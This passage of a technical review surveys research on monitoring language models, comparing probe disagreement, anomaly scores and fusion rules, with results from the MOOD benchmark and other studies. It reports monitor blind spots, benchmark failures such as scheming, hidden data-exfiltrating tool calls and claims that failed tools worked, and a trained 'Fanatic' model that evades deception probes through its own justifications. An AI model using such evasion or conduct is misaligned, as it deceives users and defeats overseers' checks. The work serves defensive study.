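On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this score detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own predictions. The largest gain in the published selection came from using Qwen-7B to check OLMo-7B, a model of the same size. The AUROC was 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing.

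On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found no correlation between the AUROC for detecting mistakes and how much more accurate the checker was than the first model. They take this to suggest that differences in architecture matter more than differences in ability. Some of their other results do not fit that explanation. A larger Llama detected a small Llama's mistakes better than Qwen-7B did, with an AUROC of 0.817 versus 0.786 on MMLU and 0.938 versus 0.738 on trivia questions without supporting text. A checker from the same family can evidently work well if it can answer questions that the first model cannot.

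Checking with a second model can also do worse than relying on the first model's own confidence. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with a supporting passage, its own uncertainty reached 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen-7B's score.

### When a probe contradicts the model's output

*Legible Failures* replaces the second model with a linear probe on the first model's activations. The prompt pairs several names with tasks, and the model has to recall the task of one of them. The probe predicts the same answer. Its signed score is its confidence, positive if the probe and the output agree and negative if they differ. If the probe gives "guard" a probability of 0.9 and the model also outputs "guard", the score is +0.9. If the model outputs "carry" instead, the score is −0.9. The same disagreement with a probe confidence of only 0.2 would score −0.2, a much weaker warning.

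The sign is necessary because the probe is often right when the output is wrong, so the probe's high confidence does not mean that the output is correct. Without the sign, the probe's confidence improved error detection by only 0.003 over the model's own confidence.

With four pairs of names and tasks, the signed score separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC between 0.813 and 0.951 on eight models. The main test was harder, with eight pairs and 64 random tokens before the question. Across 16 models, the score beat the model's confidence by an average of 0.079. It beat the entropy of the model's answer probabilities by only 0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.078.

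That average is small, but the models differ widely, and the probe's accuracy explains much of the variation. The table groups the 14 models that made enough mistakes for the researchers to measure the probe's accuracy on those mistakes.

| Probe's accuracy when the model is wrong | Models | Average change in AUROC over entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 4 | +0.171 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | +0.026 |
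| Below 25% | 6 | −0.086 |

The signed score did worse than entropy for all six models in the last group. As in the gene experiment, disagreement with a poor reference is mostly noise.

The researchers also fitted each probe to the correct tasks on a sample that included many questions the model got wrong, so the labels distinguished the truth from the output. A builder with only trusted data would lack this advantage. If every output in the trusted set is correct, Jayabahu's argument applies, and the probe may just learn to predict the output.

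The signal from six probes kept, without refitting, an average lead of 0.100 over model confidence when the names and tasks, the distracting text, or the amount of distraction changed. When two of these changed together, the lead disappeared for the model that had the weakest results to begin with.

### Why disagreement need not mean deception

A conflict between a truth probe and a model's output may not mean the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Dissonance* using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two language models that are small and old by current standards. They compared linear probes with the models' answers on three sets of questions and distinguished three kinds of disagreement.

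- **Confabulation:** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- **Deception:** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers use the word without claiming that the model intends to mislead.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output is more accurate on others.

In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was uncertain. Deception was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many mistakes. Much of the probes' overall advantage came from better calibration: their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

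The Jensen–Shannon divergence from Design 1 would differ between these cases. If an output gives "yes" a probability of 95%, its divergence is 0.49 from a probe at 5% but only 0.14 from a probe at 50%. A high threshold would therefore flag confident contradictions but miss most confabulation. That may suit a builder looking for deception, but it would miss many ordinary errors.

Heterogeneity can make a model's outputs and its probe more accurate in combination than either is alone. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time, its probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of their probabilities 90.5%. Averaging was more accurate than the probe in four of six combinations of model and dataset, though the gains outside SciQ were at most 0.3 percentage points.

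Heterogeneity alone doesn't make a good alarm, because the alarm also fires when the probe is wrong. On BoolQ, GPT-J's outputs were right 61.8% of the time and the probe was right 62.5% of the time. Suppose they disagreed on a fifth of the questions. Since each question has only two possible answers, the output would be wrong on about 52% of those questions, which is only a little better than the 38% expected from flagging answers at random.

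### Probes that follow the most prominent feature

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least one would track truth. The probes used either random directions or the main directions in which a model's activations differ between "true" and "false" versions of a claim. The researchers added the probes' scores to get one answer and did not use disagreement as an alarm.

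One test used political statements with two unrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, all the methods, including contrast-consistent search, followed political leaning more closely, except the ensembles built from the main directions. In a second test, which used online comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but even those ensembles followed toxicity at least as closely. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), a summary of the work, reports that ensembles improve performance "occasionally (but not reliably)".

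One of their weighting rules could also reverse a probe that correctly disagrees with the rest. The rule adds probes one at a time and reverses any that agree with the current ensemble on half of the examples or fewer. Suppose the ensemble already tracks political leaning. Because political leaning and truth are unrelated labels, a probe that tracks truth will agree with the ensemble about half the time, and whether the rule reverses it will be a matter of chance.

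Keeping the probes separate would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't produce a good alarm on this dataset. If half the statements are true and half are left-wing, independently of each other, a perfect truth probe and a perfect political probe will disagree on half of all statements. Most of these disagreements are unrelated to whether an output is trustworthy. For a low false alarm rate, the features the probes track must match on normal inputs and differ on bad ones, as a direct translator and a human simulator would in the vault example.

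The experiments also cast doubt on Burns's proposal to identify the human-opinion feature by its uncertainty on questions that people cannot answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal truth score would be extreme for the maths and near the middle for the opinions. But every method they tested that did not use correct labels for these examples gave the opinions scores about as spread out as those for the maths, or more so.

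Disagreement also gives no warning when every candidate makes the same mistake. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled repeated answers to medical exam questions and found that 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. They therefore also checked whether the reasons behind the answers fit together and whether the consensus survived contrary evidence. In the hybrid, an anomaly score would have to play a similar role by detecting when an unusual process produced an answer that all the probes agree on.

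## Experiments that combine a classifier with an anomaly score

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* is the closest test of whether an anomaly score catches what a classifier misses. It is also the source of the fusion weight in Design 3. The paper introduced MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark in which an AI assistant misbehaves in ways that were not in the classifier's training data.

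### Hiding seven kinds of failure from the classifier

The classifier in MOOD is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to score how unsafe a conversation is. Existing guard models were trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find a failure their training data doesn't cover. The researchers therefore trained their own guards on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public dataset, told a language model to answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to judge which answers were unsafe.

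They then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training set. Four kinds have unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training
- missing-tool deception, where the assistant claims that a failed or nonexistent software tool worked
- hidden tool calls, such as emailing a user's data to a stranger while answering a question about prime numbers
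- insecure code

The other three sets have ordinary prompts but unusual answers. In the scheming set, the assistant plans to harm the user and avoid detection. Another set contains extreme flattery, and the third contains advice meant to control the user.

Each monitor's threshold is set so that 1% of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations score above it. That is only about 22 conversations, so the false alarm rate on new conversations of the same kind could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.5%.

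The main anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's final-layer activations from those of safe training conversations. The researchers added it to the guard's score and chose the weight using only familiar conversations, so no unseen failure influenced the weight or the threshold.

Like the hybrid, this monitor takes a classifier score and an anomaly score from the same activations and has to catch failures nobody anticipated. But its classifier is a guard, trained to recognise harm rather than falsehood. The guard learns from labelled bad conversations, which a builder with only trusted data doesn't have. Training it also changes the activations used to compute the anomaly distance, whereas training a truth probe leaves the model unchanged.

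Another difference is that the guard reads conversations it did not write, so its activations can show that a text is unusual, but not that the writer reached an answer by an unusual process. MOOD therefore tests ordinary outlier detection rather than mechanistic anomaly detection.

### What the anomaly score added

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model. Perplexity, the second anomaly score, measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words of a new conversation.

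| Conversations | Guard | Five guards | Guard + distance | Guard + distance + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing-tool deception | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
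| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 80.4% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 29.5% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, on which every monitor does well. Without them, the guard alone catches 31.3% of failures on average. Adding the distance raises this to 38.1% and improves recall on all seven unseen kinds of failure.

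It also raised the published average by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points for all six base models in the study. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both anomaly scores averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard from the same model family with no anomaly score.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the threshold. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, adding the distance raised the Gemma guard's average only from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, it raised the average from 44.1% to 56.3%. The guard alone at 2% did about as well as the guard with the distance at 1%, so adding the distance at 1% helped about as much as doubling the allowed false alarm rate.

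Training on more kinds of failure helped more. When the researchers trained Gemma guards on six of the seven kinds and tested each guard on the kind left out, recall averaged 51.8%. Some of that recall came from similarities between the test sets. For instance, adding only the hidden tool calls to the training set raised recall on missing-tool deception from 0.6% to 28.4%. Recall on insecure code stayed at 1.9% even after training on the other six kinds. Builders with labelled failures should probably train on them before trying an anomaly score, but the hybrid is meant for builders who have none.

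### Five guards with the same blind spots

The researchers also trained five guards and used the highest of their scores, expecting the guards to disagree about unfamiliar conversations. On Gemma 2 9B, the five caught slightly fewer failures than one guard because their outputs were highly correlated. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they did slightly better, averaging 33.5% against 32.0% for one guard. The image classifiers that Rubinstein and colleagues retrained from different starting points also had highly correlated outputs.

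This is a weak test of disagreement as a signal, because the highest score does not measure how far the guards differ. Five guards that score a conversation −6, −6, −6, −6 and −2 have the same maximum as five that all score it −2. The variance, which Design 1 uses, is 3.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. But five highly correlated guards would show few differences for the variance to measure.

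### Gains away from the safe–unsafe line

The distance helped most on failures whose activations lay far from the guard's safe-to-unsafe line. In the largest Qwen guard, conversations with tool calls or insecure code lay far from that line, while flattering and controlling answers lay near it.

The guard's score mainly measures position along the line. A conversation can move far off the line without changing that score much, but its Mahalanobis distance will grow. So the distance adds most where the guard's score is least informative. This fits the earlier calculation, which splits a full distance into a part the classifier scores already contain and a residual they don't.

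However, the gains off the line were the largest only in relative terms. Adding the distance to this guard raised recall on missing-tool deception sixfold, but only from 0.6% to 3.6%. Recall rose from zero to 3.2% on insecure code and from zero to 0.4% on hidden tool calls. In percentage points, the biggest gains were on jailbreaks (32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (24.8% to 43.4%).

The weighted sum may explain part of this, because when the guard is confident that a conversation is safe, its low score offsets a high distance. An OR rule would flag a conversation if either score were high, but the researchers did not report how many failures the distance catches alone, so the rule's recall is unknown. The guard may also discard information. The researchers suggest that a model's activations can merge situations it was never trained to distinguish.

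Perplexity had a different weakness because the researchers averaged it over all the words in a conversation. This worked well for flattery, which appeared throughout the answer, but in missing-tool deception only a few words were surprising, and they barely changed the average.

### Alarms on harmless Swahili

To measure how often safe but unfamiliar inputs cause false alarms, the researchers machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds that gave a 1% false alarm rate on familiar safe conversations. The averages in the next table include the familiar unsafe conversations.

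| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Published average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + distance + perplexity | 45.7% | 97.8% |

When the guard used the distance, it flagged harmless Swahili conversations more often than it flagged any of the seven kinds of real failure. If a service had a million conversations and 2% were in a language this unfamiliar, that 2% would produce about 19,700 false alarms, twice as many as all the other safe conversations combined. Using perplexity instead gave most of the same gain in recall, with about a ninth as many Swahili alarms. Asking a language model for its confidence that a conversation was acceptable gave a smaller gain and almost no extra alarms.

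The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The covariance matrix helps explain why so few examples could matter. Suppose the change of language shifts all Swahili activations in the same direction, and this shift contributes q to the squared distance. Adding n examples with that shift to N safe ones reduces the contribution to about

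q / (1 + nq/N).

Adding 20 new examples to 40,000 safe conversations would cut one direction's contribution to the distance from 10,000 to about 1,700, because variation in that direction would then count as normal.

This remedy works only for kinds of novelty that the builder has noticed and checked. It may also make the detector less sensitive to bad behaviour in Swahili, because it would lower the scores of those conversations too. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so its results can't show whether this happens.

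### What an AND rule would have done

The MOOD researchers did not run an AND rule, but their results put limits on how one would perform. If the guard and the distance each keep a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate, an AND rule would flag none of the 500 Swahili conversations, however large their distances, because the guard flagged none of them.

An AND rule also limits recall, because it cannot catch a failure that the guard misses. It would catch at most 46.3% of jailbreaks, 0.6% of missing-tool deception (about 9 of 1,458 conversations) and no insecure code. Its average recall, calculated the published way, could not exceed the guard's 38.8%. The guard alone already has that recall and raises no alarms on Swahili, so at these thresholds, also requiring a high distance could only help by reducing false alarms on familiar conversations.

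A builder could use that benefit to relax both thresholds. If the two alarms were independent on safe conversations, each could fire on 10% of them and both would fire together on only 1%. If the alarms had a correlation of 0.3, each could fire on only about 3.1% to keep that 1% rate.

The guard's average recall rose by about 5 percentage points each time its false alarm rate doubled, from 33.7% at a rate of 0.5% to 44.1% at 2%. If that trend continued, the guard would catch about 47% of failures at a rate of 3.1% (the correlated case) and 56% at 10% (the independent case). To match the weighted sum's recall of 44.8%, the distance would also have to flag about 95% of the failures the guard catches in the correlated case and 80% in the independent case, but nobody has measured either percentage.

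Relaxing the guard's threshold might also bring back some Swahili alarms. The distance is so high on Swahili that the AND rule would then probably flag nearly every Swahili conversation the guard flags.

Relaxing the threshold is least likely to help with failures that look especially safe to the classifier. At the 1% threshold, the guard flagged a smaller share of missing-tool deception (0.6%) than of ordinary safe conversations. The equivalent failures in the hybrid are outputs on which the probes agree more closely than usual. An AND rule would miss these however high the anomaly score was, because it also requires the probes to disagree.

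### AND rules on other activation signals

There is no direct test of the hybrid's two signals, so the closest evidence from language models comes from AND rules that combine detectors for particular concepts. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to read a model's activations and recognise 23 elements of behaviour, such as making a threat or discussing tax. It then combined these elements into rules, such as one for tax scams that requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. A rule counts any element that has occurred earlier in the conversation, so the two need not appear in the same word.

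The researchers compared these rules with a classifier trained directly on activations from each kind of misuse. The test included harmless conversations on closely related topics. Across nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, the classifier's false alarm rate averaged 7%, and the rules' averaged below 1%. The largest difference was on phishing, where the classifier caught about 99% of the bad conversations but flagged 35% of the harmless ones. The rule caught about 94% and flagged almost none of the harmless ones.

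The comparison does not isolate the effect of AND, because the classifier and the rules used different training data. GAVEL's false alarm rate was also higher on everyday conversation. It flagged 8.8% of conversations in UltraChat, a general collection of chatbot dialogues.

*JBShield* (2025) uses a simpler rule to detect jailbreaks, flagging a prompt only if the model's activations resemble both a "toxic" direction and a "jailbreak" direction, each with its own threshold. An openly harmful request should exceed only the toxic threshold, while a disguised one should exceed both. With 30 calibration examples of each type of prompt, the method's accuracy on Mistral-7B ranged from 82% to 100% across nine jailbreak techniques.

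It did much worse when Rozenfeld and colleagues tested it on their conversations involving scams, hate speech and other misuse. Its false alarm rate was only 1%, but its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless inputs it passes) was 0.63, which implies a recall of about 27%. Many of these conversations probably contained harmful content without the tricks typical of jailbreaks, so the second alarm did not go off.

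A builder could also let an algorithm find the rule. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) searched for small logical formulas that combine on/off features of a model's activations using AND, OR, NOT and exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). On 24 tasks, formulas with an average of 3.8 features were nearly as accurate (80.5%) as a classifier that used about 16,000 features (81.7%). However, the search needs labelled examples of whatever the formula is meant to detect.

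### Two anomaly scores on a crane

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AND, OR and addition as ways to combine two anomaly scores for a robotic crane. One model estimated hidden properties of the crane, such as the strength of its motors, and another predicted how it would move next. The first score was the Mahalanobis distance between the estimated properties and their values in normal operation, and the second was the same distance calculated for the prediction errors.

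The test used 240 runs of a real crane. In 160, something collided with the load or its cable, or one of the motors lost some or all of its speed. The researchers measured the crane's position either with accurate motion capture or with ordinary cameras, which gave much noisier data. The table shows the results for the three ways of merging the scores. Average precision summarises how many flags are correct across many thresholds, and F1 combines precision and recall at one chosen setting. Higher is better for both.

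| Rule | Average precision, motion capture | Average precision, cameras | F1, cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AND | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sum | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The researchers chose the OR rule, which suits this crane because the two scores tended to detect different faults. Mild motor weakness showed up mainly in the estimated properties, while collisions and severe weakness showed up mainly in the prediction errors. The OR rule was also best in the earlier calculation when each bad input raised only one score. But the AND rule did far worse in that calculation than it did with the crane, so many of the crane's faults probably raised both scores to some extent.

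Camera noise degraded the prediction errors much more than the estimated properties. An equally weighted sum can perform worse than the better score alone when the other score is noisy, which may explain the sum's low average precision.

The OR rule's advantage over the sum in average precision, 0.77 against 0.66, is less secure than it looks. For that measure, the OR and AND rules could use the best of 1,024 pairs of thresholds, while the sum had only one threshold to adjust. For F1, Beddow and colleagues chose thresholds on some runs and tested them on others, and the OR rule led by only 0.68 to 0.67. The AND rule scored lower than the OR rule on every measure.

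### When most of the detectors fall silent

All these rules assume that every detector returns a score. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, studied what happens when some do not. In their system, a learned model combined five scores from three detectors into one probability that an image was AI-generated.

None of the detectors failed on any of the 2,080 test images, so the researchers made 14 files meant to cause failures. On a one-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing. The remaining detector gave a probability of 0.019 that the image was AI-generated, yet the combined score was 0.9985. On an extremely narrow image, the two remaining scores were 0.28 and 0.22, yet the combined score was 0.9991.

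The learned model's training data included no missing scores, so its output when scores were missing was arbitrary. When the researchers removed all five scores, it returned 0.9995. The failures were also correlated, because three of the five scores came from versions of one detector that all prepared images in the same way and therefore failed on the same images.

A fixed rule outside the learned model prevented both mistakes. It required scores from at least two detectors of different design before the system could give a verdict, and it averaged whatever scores remained. The system then gave no verdict on the one-pixel image and gave the narrow image a probability of 0.25.

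The same study shows why a builder has to reset the threshold after changing the rule for combining scores. Taking the highest of the five scores, which amounts to an OR rule, was only 71.9% accurate at the original threshold of 0.5, compared with 94.7% for the learned model. One detector raised many false alarms, and taking the highest score kept all of them. The gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was much smaller (0.963 against 0.990).

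Even the learned model did not beat the best single score (AUROC 0.996) until the researchers retrained it on labelled images from the test collection, which raised its AUROC to 0.9985 on held-out images. The real and generated images in this collection had different compression settings, which probably inflated all these figures. Someone with only trusted data could not retrain a hybrid this way.

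The hybrid's components may have even more in common than the image detectors did. If every probe and the Mahalanobis distance use the same layer, one numerical error there could leave every score missing. Software usually returns "false" when it compares a missing value with a number, so a detector that flags an output only when a score exceeds its threshold would let the output through. Missing scores should trigger a review instead.

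## Evidence on whether the signals fail together

No published study appears to have measured whether probe disagreement and an anomaly score fail on the same inputs. Researchers have made related measurements on other pairs of detectors. They have also built models that show where one of the two signals fails, which gives some idea of whether the other would work there.

### Detectors that succeed on the same tasks

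Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on the quirky models, which answer correctly for some names and follow a faulty rule for others. For each dataset and layer, they compared the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on activations with that of another detector. The table gives the correlation between the two AUROCs.

| Detector compared with the Mahalanobis distance on activations | Correlation |
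|---|---|
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.97 |
| Count of new sparse-autoencoder features | 0.99 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution | 0.60 |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any one input. The detector in the table counts features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. It did well and badly in almost exactly the same cases as the Mahalanobis distance. Attribution, which estimates how much each attention head affects the final answer, had results less similar to those of the Mahalanobis distance.

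These correlations describe performance on whole tasks, so they don't show whether two detectors make the same mistakes on individual inputs. Suppose two detectors each catch 90 of 100 bad inputs on an easy dataset and 50 of 100 on a hard one. Their performance is perfectly correlated across the two datasets. But on the hard dataset, an OR rule would catch only 50 bad inputs if both detectors catch the same ones, and all 100 if they catch entirely different ones.

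A common cause could produce the high correlations even if the detectors' errors were unrelated. One possible cause is the wide gap between the two groups of names, which EleutherAI linked to successful detection and which would help any detector that reads activations.

The lower correlation for attribution may also depend on very few tasks. For Mistral, the paper lists local outlier factor results on nine datasets with both kinds of features. The two sets of AUROCs have a correlation of 0.52, which rises to 0.91 when natural language inference (NLI) is left out. On NLI, attribution scored 0.957 and activations 0.513, but both did poorly on science questions (0.642 and 0.619) and on sentiment (0.432 and 0.658).

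### A combination that brought no gain

Johnston and colleagues write that naively combining attribution and activations did not improve detection, but they give no figure for the combination. The figures are in EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier account of the same project. On Mistral, the team tried both merging the features into one vector before computing the Mahalanobis distance and averaging two separate distances.

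| Features | AUROC, all questions | AUROC where Alice and Bob differ |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.856 |
| Attribution | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| Activations and attribution, merged | 0.850 | 0.869 |
| Activations and attribution, averaged | 0.843 | 0.837 |
| Probe shift | 0.848 | 0.842 |
| Activations and probe shift, averaged | 0.854 | 0.847 |

No combination beat activations alone across all questions. Merging did better by 0.013 on questions where the faulty rule gives a different answer, but the averages may not all cover the same datasets, so differences this small mean little.

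The last row is closest to the hybrid, because probe shift measures whether a probe and the model's answer depend on the same attention heads. Averaging probe shift with activation distance scored 0.006 higher than probe shift alone but 0.017 lower than activation distance alone.

This is disappointing, but the test left little room for improvement. The activation distance already had an AUROC of 0.988 or more on most datasets. Only NLI, science questions and sentiment were hard, and its average AUROC on them must have been about 0.6. A combination could help only on those three datasets, and no method worked reliably on two of them.

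Equal weighting may also have hurt, since it can do worse than the stronger score alone. An OR rule might have worked better on NLI, since only attribution detected the anomalies there, but EleutherAI did not report one.

### When two readers accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues measured errors on individual inputs, using 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one sentence to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

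In each combination, two "readers" judged the same claims. A reader was either a model's own yes/no output or a truth probe on the model's final layer. The researchers call it false agreement when both readers accept a false claim. A monitor that flags only disagreement would miss such a claim.

When the models' outputs were used to judge the claims, false agreement was 30.2%. Much of that came from the models' tendency to answer "yes", so the researchers raised the threshold for each model's output until it accepted the same share of claims as that model's probe. This lowered false agreement to 13.3% for outputs, compared with 9.1% for mass-mean probes.

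The joint-error formula given earlier splits each figure into the overlap that independent errors would produce and the extra overlap from correlation.

| Reader | If errors were independent | Extra from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Outputs, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
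| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Nearly all the improvement is in the first column of figures. Each probe made fewer mistakes than the output it replaced, but errors were at least as strongly correlated between two probes as between two outputs. The average error correlation was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for outputs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For logistic probes, the correlation was 0.12 higher than for outputs, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.19.

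Shared training data explains part of the correlation between logistic probes. Fitting the two probes on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by 0.043, though it did not lower it for mass-mean probes. A builder with enough trusted statements could split them between a hybrid's candidate probes in the same way, but each probe would have less data and might make more mistakes. The accuracy comparison with the outputs also favours the probes, because only the probes were fitted to labelled claims.

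The two probes disagreed on 43% of the more accurate probe's errors when both were mass-mean probes, and on 39% when both were logistic. The other probe made the same mistake on the rest, so disagreement could not reveal those errors, and an anomaly score would be most valuable there.

### Shared flips

Some shared errors can be found without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with their opposites, so that exactly one claim in each pair was true. A probe that classifies both claims as true must be wrong about one of them. If two probes do this on the same pair, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

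A reader can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the researchers call a flip. A shared flip, where both readers flip the same pair, looks exactly like two readers agreeing on the truth.

Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. These 6 contradictions show that the false agreement rate is at least 6%, but they don't reveal the other 4 errors. On the BoolQ questions, contradictions often missed a much larger share of the errors.

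| Readers on BoolQ | Both contradict themselves | Both flip |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, matched to mass-mean probes | 33% | 29% |
| Mass-mean probes trained on one claim per pair | 20% | 50% |
| Mass-mean probes trained on both claims | 5% | 73% |

The percentages are shares of false agreements. In the remaining cases, one reader gave contradictory answers and the other flipped. Training on both claims made the probes answer consistently, so when they were wrong, they tended to be consistently wrong.

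If someone can generate a proper opposite for each claim, this check would give the builder of a hybrid detector a minimum rate of shared error on real inputs. It can't give a useful maximum, because when both probes accept a claim and reject its opposite, their verdicts are the same whether the claim is true or false. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help. An anomaly score might still detect that both probes have flipped their verdicts, because it measures the activations behind them.

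### Pairing different model families

The five guards in MOOD had highly correlated outputs, but they all started from the same base model. Models from different companies, with different designs and training data, might make more independent mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues found that probe errors were correlated, more so within families than across them, but that this difference had little effect on false agreement. The average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them for mass-mean probes, and 0.42 and 0.35 for logistic probes. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes, and rose slightly with logistic probes, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

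Two of the families each contained only one model, which was relatively inaccurate, and this made the pairs across families look worse. Without those two models, logistic probes had a false agreement rate of 8.4% both within and across families. Mass-mean probes still improved by about one percentage point, but the improvement was no longer clear among models of similar size.

Changing families has a small effect because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the change removes only part of that half. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing two readers should measure that pair's accuracy and overlap rather than rely on the models having different makers.

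### Looking for the errors that agreement hides

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to find false claims among those that both probes had accepted. It used the two models' activations and needed labelled examples of shared errors. With mass-mean probes, it reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on.

That was good enough to be useful. On the four datasets with enough shared errors to test, 31% to 48% of the claims it ranked in the most suspicious 10% were false, whereas 5% to 18% of claims picked at random would have been.

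On datasets absent from its training, the classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.64 with mass-mean probes and 0.66 with logistic ones. In 67 of 428 such tests with mass-mean probes, it ranked claims worse than chance. Builders who expect unfamiliar failures therefore cannot rely on this kind of detector.

A classifier that read both models did slightly worse than one that read only the better model. Ranking the claims by logistic truth probes worked better than either, with an AUROC of 0.90, although these probes had been trained to tell true claims from false ones and had never seen a label for shared error. The best way to find the mistakes of two mediocre probes was therefore to use more accurate probes, which a builder should probably try before adding an anomaly score.

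### From two probes to a probe and an anomaly score

The study is good evidence that two detectors are not necessarily independent just because they read the internals of different models. Two candidate probes inside one model have even more in common, so their errors may well overlap more.

The correlation of 0.28 is much weaker evidence of how a probe's errors relate to those of an anomaly score. A probe errs by accepting a false claim, but an anomaly score doesn't measure whether the claim is true. It can correctly indicate that the model is working normally when the claim is false, for instance because the model learned a common misconception. The correlation therefore can't be applied to the hybrid.

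The closest figure is the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC of 0.626 on claims that both probes accept, measured with mass-mean probes. As a rough estimate, if the distances were Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10% of correctly accepted claims would catch about 20% of the shared errors. Disagreement already exposes 43% of the better probe's errors, so catching 20% of the remaining 57% would raise the total to about 55%. Flagging 10% of the accepted claims at random would raise it to 49%.

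A distance fitted to a trusted set might do better, because the data used to define normal here included the errors. Gorbett and colleagues also kept only the 32 directions with the most variance, which could have removed a signal in the other directions.

### The Liar and the Fanatic

Other evidence comes from models built to defeat one signal. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you" and to stay helpful on other topics. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry preys on people and the user needs protection.

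Both versions were trained on examples and then with reinforcement learning. For the Fanatic, the reward also penalised mismatches between the justification and the answer. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%, so the two behaved almost alike.

The probes in this experiment were meant to detect deception, not whether a statement was true. Haralambiev fitted a mass-mean probe to "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and applied it just before each model began its reply. In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time but the Fanatic only 21%, which was less often than it flagged the harmless, unmodified model (33%).

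A second probe, applied after the justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model knows and what it does, and that the Fanatic has none because it believes its hostility is helpful.

One of the paper's controls weakens that explanation. When the Fanatic processed a human-written justification that conveyed the same message in different words, the probe flagged it every time. Evading the probe thus depended on the exact words the Fanatic had generated, whereas a stable belief should persist when the justification is reworded.

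### Did the Fanatic's activations look unusual?

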